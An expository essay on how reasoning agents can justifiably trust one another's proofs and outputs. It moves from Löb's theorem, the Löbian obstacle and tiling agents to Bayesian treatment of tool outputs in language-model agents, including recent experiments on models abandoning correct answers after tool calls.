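Adding stronger axioms doesn't remove the problem. If we add to PA the assumption that everything PA proves is true, the larger system can prove that PA's theorems are true, but not that all of its own are. The problem also arises outside arithmetic, because the proof of Löb's theorem uses only the three conditions and a self-referential sentence. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies the theorem to the logics that philosophers and computer scientists use to model knowledge and belief.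 The most common logic of knowledge has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every sentence, including the false ones. Excluding self-referential sentences would avoid this result, but Ahrenbach argues that a logic for humanlike agents should include them because people can reason about them.

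### The lemma on the display

Fallenstein (2013), in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, imagines an AI that does its mathematics in PA and comes across an automated theorem prover. The AI establishes that the prover also uses PA and displays a sentence only after completing a proof of it. The prover then displays a useful lemma, *L*. From what it knows about the prover, the AI can prove that a proof of *L* exists, which is written □*L*. But to use the lemma in its own work, the AI needs *L* itself, and deriving *L* from □*L* requires □*L* → *L*.

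Because *L* is provable, Löb's theorem doesn't stop the AI from proving □*L* → *L*. But the 12 lines above would mechanically turn a proof of □*L* → *L* into a proof of *L*, so the AI can't prove the conditional without, in effect, proving the lemma for itself.

Naturalistic trust is an agent's ability to accept a conclusion reached elsewhere in the world by a reasoner it knows to be like itself. Fallenstein's AI lacks this ability. It treats a proof it has checked itself differently from one checked by a machine in front of it, although it knows that the two checks are the same. This looks like the favoritism that Christensen's principle of impartiality forbids, but the AI is confident that the machine is reliable and only lacks a rule that would let it act on that confidence.

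Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes the same problem with a helper in place of the stranger's machine. A machine M builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. M may take a certain action only once it has verified a sentence *A*. The assistant, which uses M's own axioms, reports a proof of *A*. M can't act on the report, but it can fetch the proof and check every line, as modern proof checkers do. This repeats work, although checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But Weaver points out that M might have a short proof that a proof of *A* exists, while the proof of *A* itself is too long to write out. M then can't check the proof, so it can't act on *A* even though it has, in a sense, established *A* on its own.

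Another solution is to give the agent more axioms than the prover. An agent that uses PA plus the assumption that PA is sound can accept *L* straight from the display. This works well for a tool, which can be weaker than the agent that uses it, but not for a copy, which has the same axioms as the agent. If a chain of agents trusted each other this way, each would have to be weaker than the one relying on it.

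*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes to keep the extra assumption out of the logic. People can't prove that their reasoning is sound either. They believe that it is, test the belief against experience, and revise it when it fails. An agent with such a belief about its logic could accept proofs in that logic from any source. A commenter objected that the logic and the belief together make a new system. The agent could trust others that use the logic alone, but not others that also rely on the belief, as it does itself. The objection seems right about copies. The proposal still works for the display, because the theorem prover works in PA and relies on no beliefs about PA.

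### A copy's decision and an old notebook

*Vingean Reflection* (Demski, 2015) records two further cases that came out of discussions at a 2015 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley.

In the imitation problem, an agent faces a decision that would take a lot of computation. It sees a copy of itself, in a situation that is the same in every relevant way, take action *a*. It can prove that the copy takes only actions that are provably safe. The agent still can't justify skipping the computation and taking *a* too, because it can prove only that there is a proof that *a* is safe, and again it can't conclude from this that *a* is safe.

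In the notebook problem, the source is the agent's own past. The agent has almost run out of internal storage, so it keeps some of its results in an external notebook. It proves a difficult theorem, writes it down, and looks it up a week later when it needs it again. From the entry, it can infer that it must have proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. Otto automatically endorsed whatever his notebook contained, but this agent can only treat its notebook as a record of what somebody once proved.

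The notebook problem makes the line between an agent's own reasoning and outside evidence look arbitrary. A designer can program an agent to trust its internal memory. The agent then treats a sentence stored there as a premise, but treats the same sentence on paper only as evidence of a proof. A comment under Fallenstein's post describes a program that writes "a proof of X exists" to a laptop's disk, shuts down, restarts and reads the entry. An earlier run of the program wrote the entry, and it is hard to say whether that counts as the program's own reasoning. The discussion also raises the possibility that somebody else put a false entry there, which is a good reason for the program not to trust everything on the disk.

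### Counting the layers

Weaver suggests changing what the agent may act on instead of what it believes. Suppose the AI in front of the display takes an action only after proving it safe. Under Weaver's rule, it may also act if it has proved that the action is provably safe, or provably provably safe, and so on for any number of layers.

This makes the lemma usable. Suppose the AI can prove that if *L* holds, action X is safe. By P1 it can prove that this conditional is provable, and from the display it knows that *L* is provable. By P2 it can then prove that "X is safe" is provable, so the rule lets it take action X. It never has to add *L* to its beliefs, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this. If PA is sound, the rule never permits an unsafe action, because anything that PA proves to be provable is provable, and therefore true.

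Fallenstein and Yudkowsky were skeptical when they heard the idea. Suppose the theorem prover adopts the AI's relaxed standard and displays a sentence when it has a proof of it, a proof that there is a proof, or any longer chain of this kind. When *L* appears, the AI can prove only that *L* has some number of boxes in front of it. The rule requires a particular number, so the AI still can't use *L*, even though it and the prover share the same standard. It could use *L* if the prover also displayed the number.

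Fallenstein came to think that this fussiness about the number is reasonable, and used a parable to explain why. A young mathematician tells you about a theorem that solves a problem of yours. When you ask for the proof, she says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor, after making certain that her advisor reasons exactly as she does and never asserts anything without having proved it. The advisor had heard it from an earlier advisor, after the same checks. In the parable, history has no beginning, so the chain of advisors goes back forever. Nobody in the chain ever proved the theorem, although each of them had what looked like an excellent reason to believe it.

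Trust that works like this can support any claim at all, including 0 = 1. Fallenstein connects the parable to PA*, a system made up of PA plus the assumption that whatever PA* proves is true. By Löb's theorem, PA* is inconsistent. A sound rule of trust therefore has to guarantee that a finite number of steps leads back to someone who did the work. Displaying the number of layers provides this guarantee. A prover that takes a theorem from a display showing 1,584 must itself show at least 1,585, so the number falls with every step back along the chain, and it can't fall forever.

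Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that such chains can exist only in infinitely large worlds. The reply is that ordinary mathematics can describe such worlds, so a rule that broke down in them would let a reasoner derive a contradiction. The same failure also has a finite version, in which two copies each accept a theorem because the other asserts it. Counting layers prevents this too, since each copy's number would have to be higher than the other's.

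According to Demski, the proposal solves the notebook problem "in some sense" but not the imitation problem. When an agent reads an old entry, it adds a box to it, which doesn't change what the agent may do. An agent that watches its copy act can prove that there was a proof of safety with some number of boxes, but it can't tell from the action how many.

A commenter argued that the apparent solution to the imitation problem shouldn't work. Suppose a perfect predictor tells the agent that the agent is about to take action *a*. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that *a* is safe and takes it. The prediction comes true, but *a* could have been anything, because no one checked it. The commenter concluded that for every decision, some particular version of the agent should have done the verification. Demski accepted the point and edited the post so that the agent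 knows its copy is deciding on its own, or at least that the chain of imitation ends with a copy that did. Imitation then reduces the verification work without eliminating it, but the agent still needs some way to learn that the condition holds.

Counting layers also fails in cases that involve no copies. In one of Weaver's examples, M proves "either *A* is true or *A* is provable". Either half would be enough for M to act, but M may not be able to prove either one on its own. In another case, M can prove that *A*(*n*) is provable for every number *n*, but not that *A*(*n*) holds for every *n*. For example, let *A*(*n*) be the statement that *n* doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1. PA can prove that all of these statements are provable, because if *n* doesn't code such a proof, a finite calculation confirms it, and if *n* does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. But if PA could conclude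 that no number codes such a proof, it would have proved its own consistency.

The agent can't just delete every "it is provable that" from a sentence, either. PA proves that if it can prove its own consistency, then it can prove 0 = 1. Removing the references to provability turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver's full proposal introduces a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. Its axioms allow the step from *A* to "*A* is assertible" but include no general rule for the reverse step. With this restriction, and without the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false, a system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. M may then act on any assertible sentence, which resolves the case of its assistant's report and the other cases above. This meets the practical aim, but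 M still can't conclude that its assistant's theorems are true, and it has to keep a record of how it came by them.

Delegating actions to a second agent is harder than delegating proofs, because M has to approve in advance every judgment that agent might make, rather than one theorem it has reported. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the second agent think but not act, which makes it a theorem-proving assistant again. He also constructs a system in which agents can act for one another, but acknowledges that it has a nonstandard flavor.

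### Doing without certainty

Readers of Fallenstein's post asked why this should matter to a real machine. Even a tiny chance that the theorem prover has made a mistake seems to undermine both the problem and its solution, because nobody could then prove that a displayed lemma has a proof. One commenter recommended that an agent treat both its own results and those from others as less than certain. If the agent and its copy each make a mistake in one proof in a thousand, the agent can assign a probability of 99.9% to each theorem from either one and use both sets of results.

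This kind of doubt also resolves the thesis advisor problem. Another commenter pointed out that a chain of trust gets weaker with every link, and that someone who needs the result badly enough will eventually ask for the proof. If each link has an independent 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all the links in a chain of 69 are sound is only about 50%. We can see without counting boxes that an infinite chain provides no support.

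A reply in the same discussion defended the work on pure logic. Researchers in 2013 had no good theory of how to assign probabilities to logical statements, and the obstacle might have remained even if they had one. An AI would also probably use deductive logic to study another AI's source code. These were reasonable grounds for studying the obstacle, but they don't show that it would affect an agent that accepts theorems with high confidence.

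*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. It can fail when "PA proves *A*" is replaced with "I give *A* a probability of at least 90%", as the case where *A* is 0 = 1 shows. Suppose the agent can prove that 0 = 1 is false and that its probabilities for a claim and its opposite add up to 1. It can then prove that it doesn't give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90%. So it can prove the conditional "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem applied, the agent would have to prove that 0 = 1. PA avoids this only because it can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1.

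Löb's proof fails for a probabilistic reasoner at line 6, which requires exact knowledge of one's own state, because such a reasoner can't have that knowledge. Consider the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 30%". If the agent knew its probability exactly, a figure below 30% would make the sentence true and a figure of 30% or more would make it false, so no figure would be stable. Paul Christiano and others proposed a framework in 2013 in which the agent knows its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin. The agent can then settle on almost exactly 30% without knowing whether its probability is below 30%, and that small margin is enough to block Löb's argument.

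Giving up Löb's theorem has a drawback, because the theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Löb's theorem lets programs that can read each other's source code prove that they will cooperate. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that losing the theorem removes the obstacle to self-trust but seemed to rule out a probabilistic version of this argument. It explores a related result, the Payor Lemma, as a replacement.

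The best-developed theory of probabilities for mathematical claims is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016. It treats probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that meets this standard is called a logical inductor. It needn't know every consequence of its axioms, but its prices gradually come to reflect any pattern that such a trader could exploit.

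Logical inductors have a property called self-trust. Roughly, if such a reasoner supposes that it will later give a claim *H* a probability of at least *p*, then it gives *H* a probability of at least *p* now:

*P*now(*H* | *P*later(*H*) ≥ *p*) ≳ *p*.

This resembles van Fraassen's Reflection principle, with an inequality in place of the equals sign. It also avoids the case of Bob, who expects to be drunk at midnight, because the later reasoner is the same algorithm after more computation. A copy that has run the same algorithm for longer on the same inputs will have exactly the beliefs the agent would reach, so the property should also cover the copy's reports if the agent knows the copy has done this.

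However, the guarantee holds only in the long run. The ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks toward zero as the reasoner keeps running, but the theorem doesn't establish how long that takes. Demski and colleagues warn that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The result shows that self-trust is possible without contradiction, but an agent can't use it to decide how far to trust a particular report today.

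*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) raises a similar possibility for a heuristic estimator, a procedure that would revise its estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. An estimator with self-trust would revise its estimate when it learned that an argument for a claim exists, without needing to see the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this kind of self-trust, but the details depend on how the estimator would work, which is still unclear.

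### Trust as leaving the other agent alone

Demski and colleagues study trust in decisions instead of reports. They define it between "agent-moments", meaning agents at the time of a single decision. Two agent-moments may belong to one agent at different times or to separate agents. Given a set of possible modifications, one agent-moment trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. A property of an agent "tiles" if earlier agent-moments trust later ones to keep it.

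Their theorems concern updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would be in. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy (a response to every possible observation) at once. The theorem for this version assumes Policy Fairness, which means that a policy's expected value depends only on the agent's outward behavior. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behavior without it. Policy Fairness makes the two equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

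The paper treats this result as unsatisfying because an agent that has made all its choices at once has no later decision-maker to trust. Realistic agents have to work out some decisions as they come up. The paper therefore calls for theorems that meet Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean Principle, under which the trusting agent needn't be able to predict what the other will do.

In the other version of the theory, an agent chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self presses green with probability *q*, green is worth $10*q* and red is worth $5(1 − *q*). Red looks better whenever *q* is below one third, even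 though pressing green both times is the best policy. An agent in this position would have a reason to reprogram its other self.

Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming Policy Coordination: whenever another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good as the agent's own action. From this and Policy Fairness, they prove that the agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action. But they concede that the result depends too heavily on the coordination assumption. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of its own decisions, not because it has worked out anything about how it makes them.

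Their third theorem comes closer to that. The agent knows that its other decisions will follow the same rule as this one, but not which actions the rule will select. However, each self-modification may change only one response, and the agent needs a strong assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Roughly, the agent must value "whatever action turns out best" at least as highly as it would value that action if it knew what it was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present all these results as mathematical sketches.

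The theorems also don't show that an agent that trusts its copy should believe what the copy says. An agent might not want to change how its copy makes decisions but still doubt the copy's latest answer, perhaps because the question was hard. The definition of trust fits the imitation problem better than it fits the lemma on the display. Even in the imitation problem, it establishes only that the agent would leave its copy unchanged, not that the agent should do what the copy does.

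Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. In *understanding trust project update* (2026), Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems treat self-modification as a separate class of actions that always work as intended, while the new paper allows every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lets the agent misjudge the value of its future choice by some amount. The error doesn't grow in the rest of the proof, so the agent's preference for modifying itself can't exceed that amount. For agents that learn, the average error over time shrinks to zero. The result still depends on other assumptions, such as that the agent's choices in different situations are independent, or else on the agent exploring its options.

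Language-model agents don't derive their beliefs from a fixed list of axioms, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from using a lemma that a copy has proved. A bigger risk for them is the situation of the thesis advisors, in which every copy repeats a result that none has checked. How one agent can justifiably trust another is still an open question even in theory, and Demski's research description for MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety researchers, lists it among the field's "fundamental unknowns".

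## How far a tool's answer should change an agent's mind

An agent that works with degrees of confidence can use a tool's answer without proof that the tool is right. It still has to decide whether to call the tool and, once it has the tool's answer, how much to change its own answer. These decisions are separate, since an agent can be right to call a tool and also right to keep its original answer.

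### When a call is worth making

Wang and colleagues' Theory of Agent framework treats reasoning and acting as equal ways of gaining knowledge, each justified only to the extent that it can reduce the uncertainty left in a task. A model can complete some tasks reliably by reasoning alone and others only with outside help. The line between them is the model's knowledge boundary. This boundary differs from model to model, and an agent can't observe its own, so it has to estimate which side a task falls on.

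Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that it can finish the task without external tools, given everything in its context, and let α be a confidence threshold. The agent keeps reasoning if *p* ≥ α and calls a tool if *p* < α. The estimate changes as the agent works. In the bus company example, the agent can't get the yearly passenger totals by reasoning, so *p* starts near zero and it queries the database. Once the totals are in its context, it can probably do the division itself, so *p* should now be above α and the agent keeps reasoning without tools.

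This seems to be the wrong advice. Suppose the agent gets such divisions right 97% of the time unaided and 99.9% of the time with a code interpreter, that α is 0.95, and that a wrong percentage would mean reprinting the report for $1,000. The rule is against calling the interpreter, although the call would save $29 on average and cost a fraction of a cent. If *q* is the chance of success with the tool, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of the call, the call is worth making when

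(*q* − *p*)*L* > *c*.

Decision theorists call this kind of gain the value of information, and *ToolGate* (2026) applies the idea to tool calls. Wang and colleagues let α vary with risk tolerance and efficiency, so a designer could set it to *q* − *c*/*L* and get the same decisions. But α would then depend on the tool and on how bad a mistake would be, and the agent would often call tools for tasks it could do reliably itself.

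Wang and colleagues defend their rule differently, arguing that each task requires a minimum of "epistemic effort" from a given agent, which the agent can shift between reasoning and tools but can't avoid. No successful policy can use less than this minimum, because they define it as the least effort that any successful policy uses. But successful policies can still require different amounts of effort. For example, a model needs far more work to do a long multiplication by reasoning alone than by running code.

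*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tool calls help by running models on each question without a tool, with a compulsory tool call, and with a free choice. In one test, models described 500 entities mentioned in real chat logs, with web search as the tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it chose whether to search. Picking the better of the first two results for each question would have given 0.94, with searches on 39% of questions. That is an upper bound, because nobody knows in advance which result will be better. Some of the gap is probably also luck, since the better of two noisy scores is higher on average than either one alone, even when searching makes no difference.

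For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, the effect of searching depended on how well the model answered without it. Searching improved 44% of the 350 answers that had been poor or middling and worsened 32% of the 150 that had been good. A free calculator did little harm on pure multiplication when the models used it successfully. On word problems with large numbers, where a model must also work out what to calculate and how to use the result, the calculator produced both gains and losses.

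An agent therefore needs to estimate both *p* and *q*, and *q* seems to be harder. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations. For most models, the classifiers were better than the model's own statements at predicting whether it needed help, but they couldn't reliably predict whether the tool would help. A model's activations carry information about what the model knows, but whether a search will help also depends on what the search engine returns. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a similar classifier cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%.

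### Whether needless calls stunt an agent

Wang and colleagues have another objection to needless tool calls, even cheap and accurate ones. They argue that if an agent systematically delegates tasks it could do itself, its own reasoning on those tasks won't improve through experience.

This argument is weak for an agent already in use, because its weights normally stay fixed between tasks. Doing a thousand divisions unaided doesn't make it better at the next one. Wang and colleagues themselves define the knowledge boundary for a "fixed agent", whose memory and tools don't change. An agent that keeps notes can learn from one task to the next, but it can also write down what it learned from a tool.

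Their detailed argument is about training, where it is more plausible. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for a correct final answer. If calling a tool reliably earns the reward, the model gets little practice at working out the answer itself, so training doesn't strengthen that reasoning.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two models to answer questions about detailed images, once with a tool for cropping and zooming and once without it, then tested all the resulting models without the tool. Training with the tool made almost no difference to accuracy on this test. Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.636 after training with the tool and 0.644 after training without it, while Qwen3-VL scored 0.681 and 0.678 respectively.

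Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, found something closer to stagnation. They trained the same vision model with and without tools, four times each. Training with tools was faster and reached a higher peak, 0.76 against 0.72, but performance then declined, while the models without tools kept improving. Some of the benefit did remain when the tools were removed. When the answer was visible in the image as the model received it, the tool-trained model, working without tools, solved 14% of questions that its counterpart failed, down from a peak of about 19%. When the image had lost the relevant detail, the figure was about 2%, which is no more than noise. These figures leave out questions that only the counterpart could solve.

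Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained models to use search and code while discouraging needless calls. After training, their larger model solved 91.4% of a set of grade-school math problems without tools, compared with 91.6% before. Kumar and colleagues present this as evidence that tool training preserved the model's abilities. But Wang and colleagues predict a lack of improvement rather than a loss, and the score didn't improve even though the training included problems of this kind. The result doesn't settle the matter, because the model already scored above 90% and had little room to improve.

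### Adding the evidence

According to Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of how language models use uncertainty, most methods for agents address whether to call a tool but not how to handle errors in its output. Probability theory has a standard answer to the second problem. If *H* is a claim and *E* is the tool's report, Bayes' theorem gives

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*).

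The same formula holds for the claim that *H* is false, written ¬*H*. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels *P*(*E*), and taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln [*P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | ¬*H*)].

The last term is the epistemic weight of the report. It depends on how much more likely the tool would be to give this report if the claim were true than if it were false.

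Suppose the agent is 90% sure that one of the company's routes ran on Sundays, and it consults an independent tool that answers such questions correctly 80% of the time. The agent starts with log-odds of 2.197. The tool's answer adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386, if it is yes and subtracts the same amount if it is no.

| Tool's answer | Chance of this answer | New log-odds | New confidence that the route ran |
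|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 74% | 2.197 + 1.386 = 3.583 | 97% |
| No | 26% | 2.197 − 1.386 = 0.811 | 69% |

When the tool disagrees, the agent should become much less confident in its answer but still keep it. Switching to the tool's answer would make sense only if the tool were right more than 90% of the time. The calculation is the same as for the two friends who disagreed about a horse race, even though one of the sources is now a program.

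The example also shows when a call is worth making. If the agent has to answer yes or no, consulting this tool is pointless, because the agent will answer yes whatever the tool returns and be right 90% of the time. The tool becomes useful if the agent has a third option. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100, and the agent can ask a manager who knows the answer, at a cost of $20 in her time. Without the tool, the agent should answer yes, at an expected loss of $10. With the tool, it should answer yes if the tool agrees and ask the manager if it doesn't. The chance that the agent and the tool are both wrong is 2%, which costs $2 on average, and the agent asks the manager 26% of the time, which costs $5.20 on average. The expected loss falls to $7.20, so the call is worth making if it costs less than $2.80.

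These figures assume that the agent's confidence is well calibrated. If it claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time in such cases, its log-odds should start at 0.847. A contrary answer from the tool should lower them to −0.539, a probability of 37%, so the agent should switch to the tool's answer. An overconfident agent will wrongly keep its own answer in cases like this.

They also assume that the tool is equally reliable whichever answer is correct, but many tools aren't. Suppose a timetable archive lists 60% of the Sunday services that ran and wrongly lists 1% of those that didn't. Finding the route there has a weight of ln(0.60/0.01), or 4.09, enough to raise the agent's confidence from 90% to over 99%. Not finding it has a weight of −0.91, which lowers the agent's confidence from 90% to 78%. An overall reliability figure wouldn't show this difference.

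Finally, a tool is independent if it is no more likely to be wrong when the agent is wrong than when the agent is right. If a search engine returns the same mistaken web page that the model learned from in training, its agreement with the model adds little evidence. The problem is larger when several sources share the same mistakes, as can happen with copies of the agent.

Output that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a weight of zero, and the agent should ignore it. Kumar and colleagues tested whether their trained models ignored such output. They picked questions that the original model could answer from memory, forced the trained model to search, and replaced the results with useless text. The larger model's accuracy was 85.5% with real search results, 79.5% with a passage about something else and 78% with garbled text. The useless text had a fairly small effect,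 but a model that ignored it completely would have lost only the help that the real results gave.

### Averaging instead of adding

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, model belief revision differently. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability an agent gives to answer *a* before it calls a tool, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the tool's evidence supports. The agent's revised belief is

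*R*(*a*) ∝ *P*(*a*)^(1−λ) × *Q*(*a*)^λ,

where ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the tool's "revision authority". At 0 the agent keeps its original belief, and at 1 it adopts *Q* completely. Zhao and colleagues derive the formula by looking for the belief that stays as close as possible to both *P* and *Q*, with closeness to *Q* counting for a share λ of the total. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

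If we consider only the correct answer against all the others, the formula becomes a weighted average of log-odds:

ρ = (1 − λ)η + λν.

Here η is the log-odds the agent gave the correct answer before the call, ν is the log-odds the tool's evidence supports, and ρ is the result.

Their main theorem concerns the best value of λ. The agent can't know beforehand what the tool will return, so they replace ν with a random quantity *M*. They measure the agent's loss by −ln *r*, where *r* is the probability it ends up giving to the correct answer. Starting from λ = 0, the expected loss changes at a rate of

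−(1 − *p*)(E[*M*] − η),

where *p* is now the agent's initial probability for the correct answer and E[*M*] is the expected value of *M*. If η is at least as large as E[*M*], the loss doesn't fall at first. The loss is also a convex function of λ, so its slope never decreases, and it can't fall later either. The best authority is therefore zero. If η is smaller than E[*M*], some positive authority reduces the loss.

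This seems to imply that an agent should ignore any tool less reliable than its own reasoning, which contradicts the Bayesian calculation. The results differ because Bayes' theorem adds the evidence, while pooling averages it. In the Sunday example, giving the agent and the tool equal weight yields log-odds of (2.197 + 1.386)/2 = 1.79 when they agree, so confirmation from an independent tool lowers the agent's confidence from 90% to about 86%.

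Averaging two opinions makes sense when they rest on the same evidence, because the second then adds nothing new, but it makes no sense for two independent observations. The theorem shows that an agent shouldn't average its belief with a weaker one, and an agent that adds up its evidence never does this.

Even an agent that has to use pooling faces a further problem. In the theorem, η is the agent's support for the correct answer, but the agent knows only its support for the answer it favors. In the Sunday example, the tool's average support for the correct answer is 0.8 × 1.386 − 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.83. In the 90% of cases where the agent's favored answer is correct, giving the tool a little authority raises the expected loss at a rate of 0.14. In the other 10%, η is −2.197, and a little authority lowers the expected loss at a rate of 2.73. Averaged over both cases, the expected loss falls at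 a rate of 0.15. The agent can't tell which case it is in, so it should give the tool some authority, and the best single value of λ is about 0.3.

The conflict with Bayes' theorem disappears if *Q* already combines the tool's report with everything the agent knew before, because *Q* is then the Bayesian result and the agent should adopt it completely. Zhao and colleagues call *Q* the "tool-conditioned" belief, which allows this reading. But a language model that has just read a tool's output may not have combined the evidence correctly, and experiments are needed to check whether it has.

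### Where correct answers flipped

Zhao and colleagues gave three open models multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks in science, mathematics and general knowledge. The models could run Python and search Wikipedia. At each tool call, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each option before and after it read the output. They couldn't observe E[*M*], so they estimated it as the average probability of the correct answer after the tool call in similar cases.

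One study recorded 84,347 changes of belief in its main model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, after the model saw a tool's answer. In 13,756 of these, the model initially supported the correct answer more strongly than the tool was estimated to. In this group, 15.2% of the changes were harmful flips, from a correct answer to a wrong one, and the average probability of the correct answer fell by 11.3 percentage points. In the other 70,591, only 0.5% were harmful flips, and the average probability rose by 22.7 points. Harmful flips were also more common in the first group for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano (33.0% against 0.9%) and Qwen3.5-9B (24.5% against 0.1%).

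Part of this contrast arises because a model can only lose a correct answer it already had, and in many of the 70,591 cases it started out wrong. To allow for starting confidence, Zhao and colleagues kept each case's initial belief and randomly reassigned the changes among cases. They then counted how often the probability of the correct answer fell from above 50% to below it. Among cases above the threshold, the real rate was 15.3%, compared with 6.1% after shuffling, or 10.2% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. Confident correct answers do seem unusually vulnerable, but less so than the headline figures suggest. The threshold also depends on the outcomes of similar cases, so it partly separates cases where tool calls tend to do harm from cases where they don't. Tools still helped overall, raising the average probability of the correct answer by 17.2 points.

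One of the harmful flips involved C(85,82), the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. The model first gave a probability of 0.99 to the correct option, which stated that 98,770 and C(85,3) were both right. Python then returned 98,770 for both C(85,82) and C(85,3). The model switched to an option that gave only the number, on the grounds that a single value was more direct, and gave that option a probability of 0.99.

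Zhao and colleagues describe this as giving too much authority to outside evidence, but Python's output supported the model's original answer, and nothing in it favored the other option. The model made its mistake in the reasoning that followed. An agent that trusted Python completely and read the question carefully would have kept the right answer.

They also had experts examine 240 traces, 80 from each model, in which the model used a tool and finished with a wrong answer.

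| What happened | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The model absorbed contradictory tool evidence anyway | 34.6% |
| The model treated irrelevant evidence as support | 24.6% |
| The model took partial evidence at face value | 15.4% |
| The model misinterpreted correct evidence | 15.0% |
| Unclear | 10.4% |

The experts agreed only moderately on these categories. The models also differed a great deal, with contradictory evidence accounting for 55% of Qwen3-Coder's failures but 16% of Nemotron's. In 167 of the 240 traces, the model's initial support for the correct answer was no higher than the estimated support from the tool, so the theorem's recommendation to ignore the tool does not apply to them.

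The largest category, "contradictory", may be evidence that the models trusted their tools too little. In a separate automatic audit of 5,725 wrong traces, the word meant that the tool's evidence conflicted with the model's final answer. If the experts used it the same way, the models should have given that evidence more weight. Confidence was also a poor warning sign in the automatic audit. When the evidence contradicted the wrong answer or was irrelevant to it, the model still gave that answer a probability of at least 0.8 in 98.2% of cases.

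### The same clue under different labels

If authority matters, a model should react differently to the same statement when it seems to come from a different source. To test this, Zhao and colleagues chose questions on which a tool call had led Qwen3-Coder from a confident correct answer to a wrong one. Annotators condensed the misleading information from each trace into a short clue. The researchers then asked each model the questions without tools and kept the cases where it was correct and highly confident before seeing the clue.

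The same clue appeared, word for word, in four versions. The "tool" version attributed it to an external tool, and the "context" version presented it as additional reference information. The "reflection" version began "Your earlier reasoning may have overlooked the following clue". The last version repeated the tool wording but warned that external tools can hallucinate or return incorrect numbers. The figures show how often the model abandoned its correct answer.

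| Model | Reflection | Tool | Context | Tool with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 78.6% | 77.0% | 63.7% | 37.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.1% | 51.9% | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.0% | 20.5% | 41.9% | 0.0% |
| Average | 69.2% | 49.8% | 44.1% | 19.1% |

On average, the clue did the most damage when the prompt presented it as something missing from the model's own reasoning. This suggests that treating outside information as a correction to one's own thinking can be more dangerous than treating it as a tool's report. But this reflection wording also implies that the earlier answer was wrong, which is a reason to reconsider regardless of the clue. In a control test on Qwen3-Coder with no clue, the reflection wording flipped 9.8% of answers, compared with 2.0% for the tool wording. The ranking of the labels also varied between models. Qwen3.5-9B was half as likely to change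 its answer for a tool as for reference information, while the other two models were more likely to change theirs for a tool.

The warning reduced flips in every model. But because every clue was false, the experiment can't distinguish a model that weighs tool reports better from one that ignores them. Qwen3.5-9B never changed its answer after the warning, which was ideal here but would be a serious fault in an agent whose tool is usually right. A Bayesian agent would need the tool's error rate, which the warning didn't give.

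### Choosing between two runs

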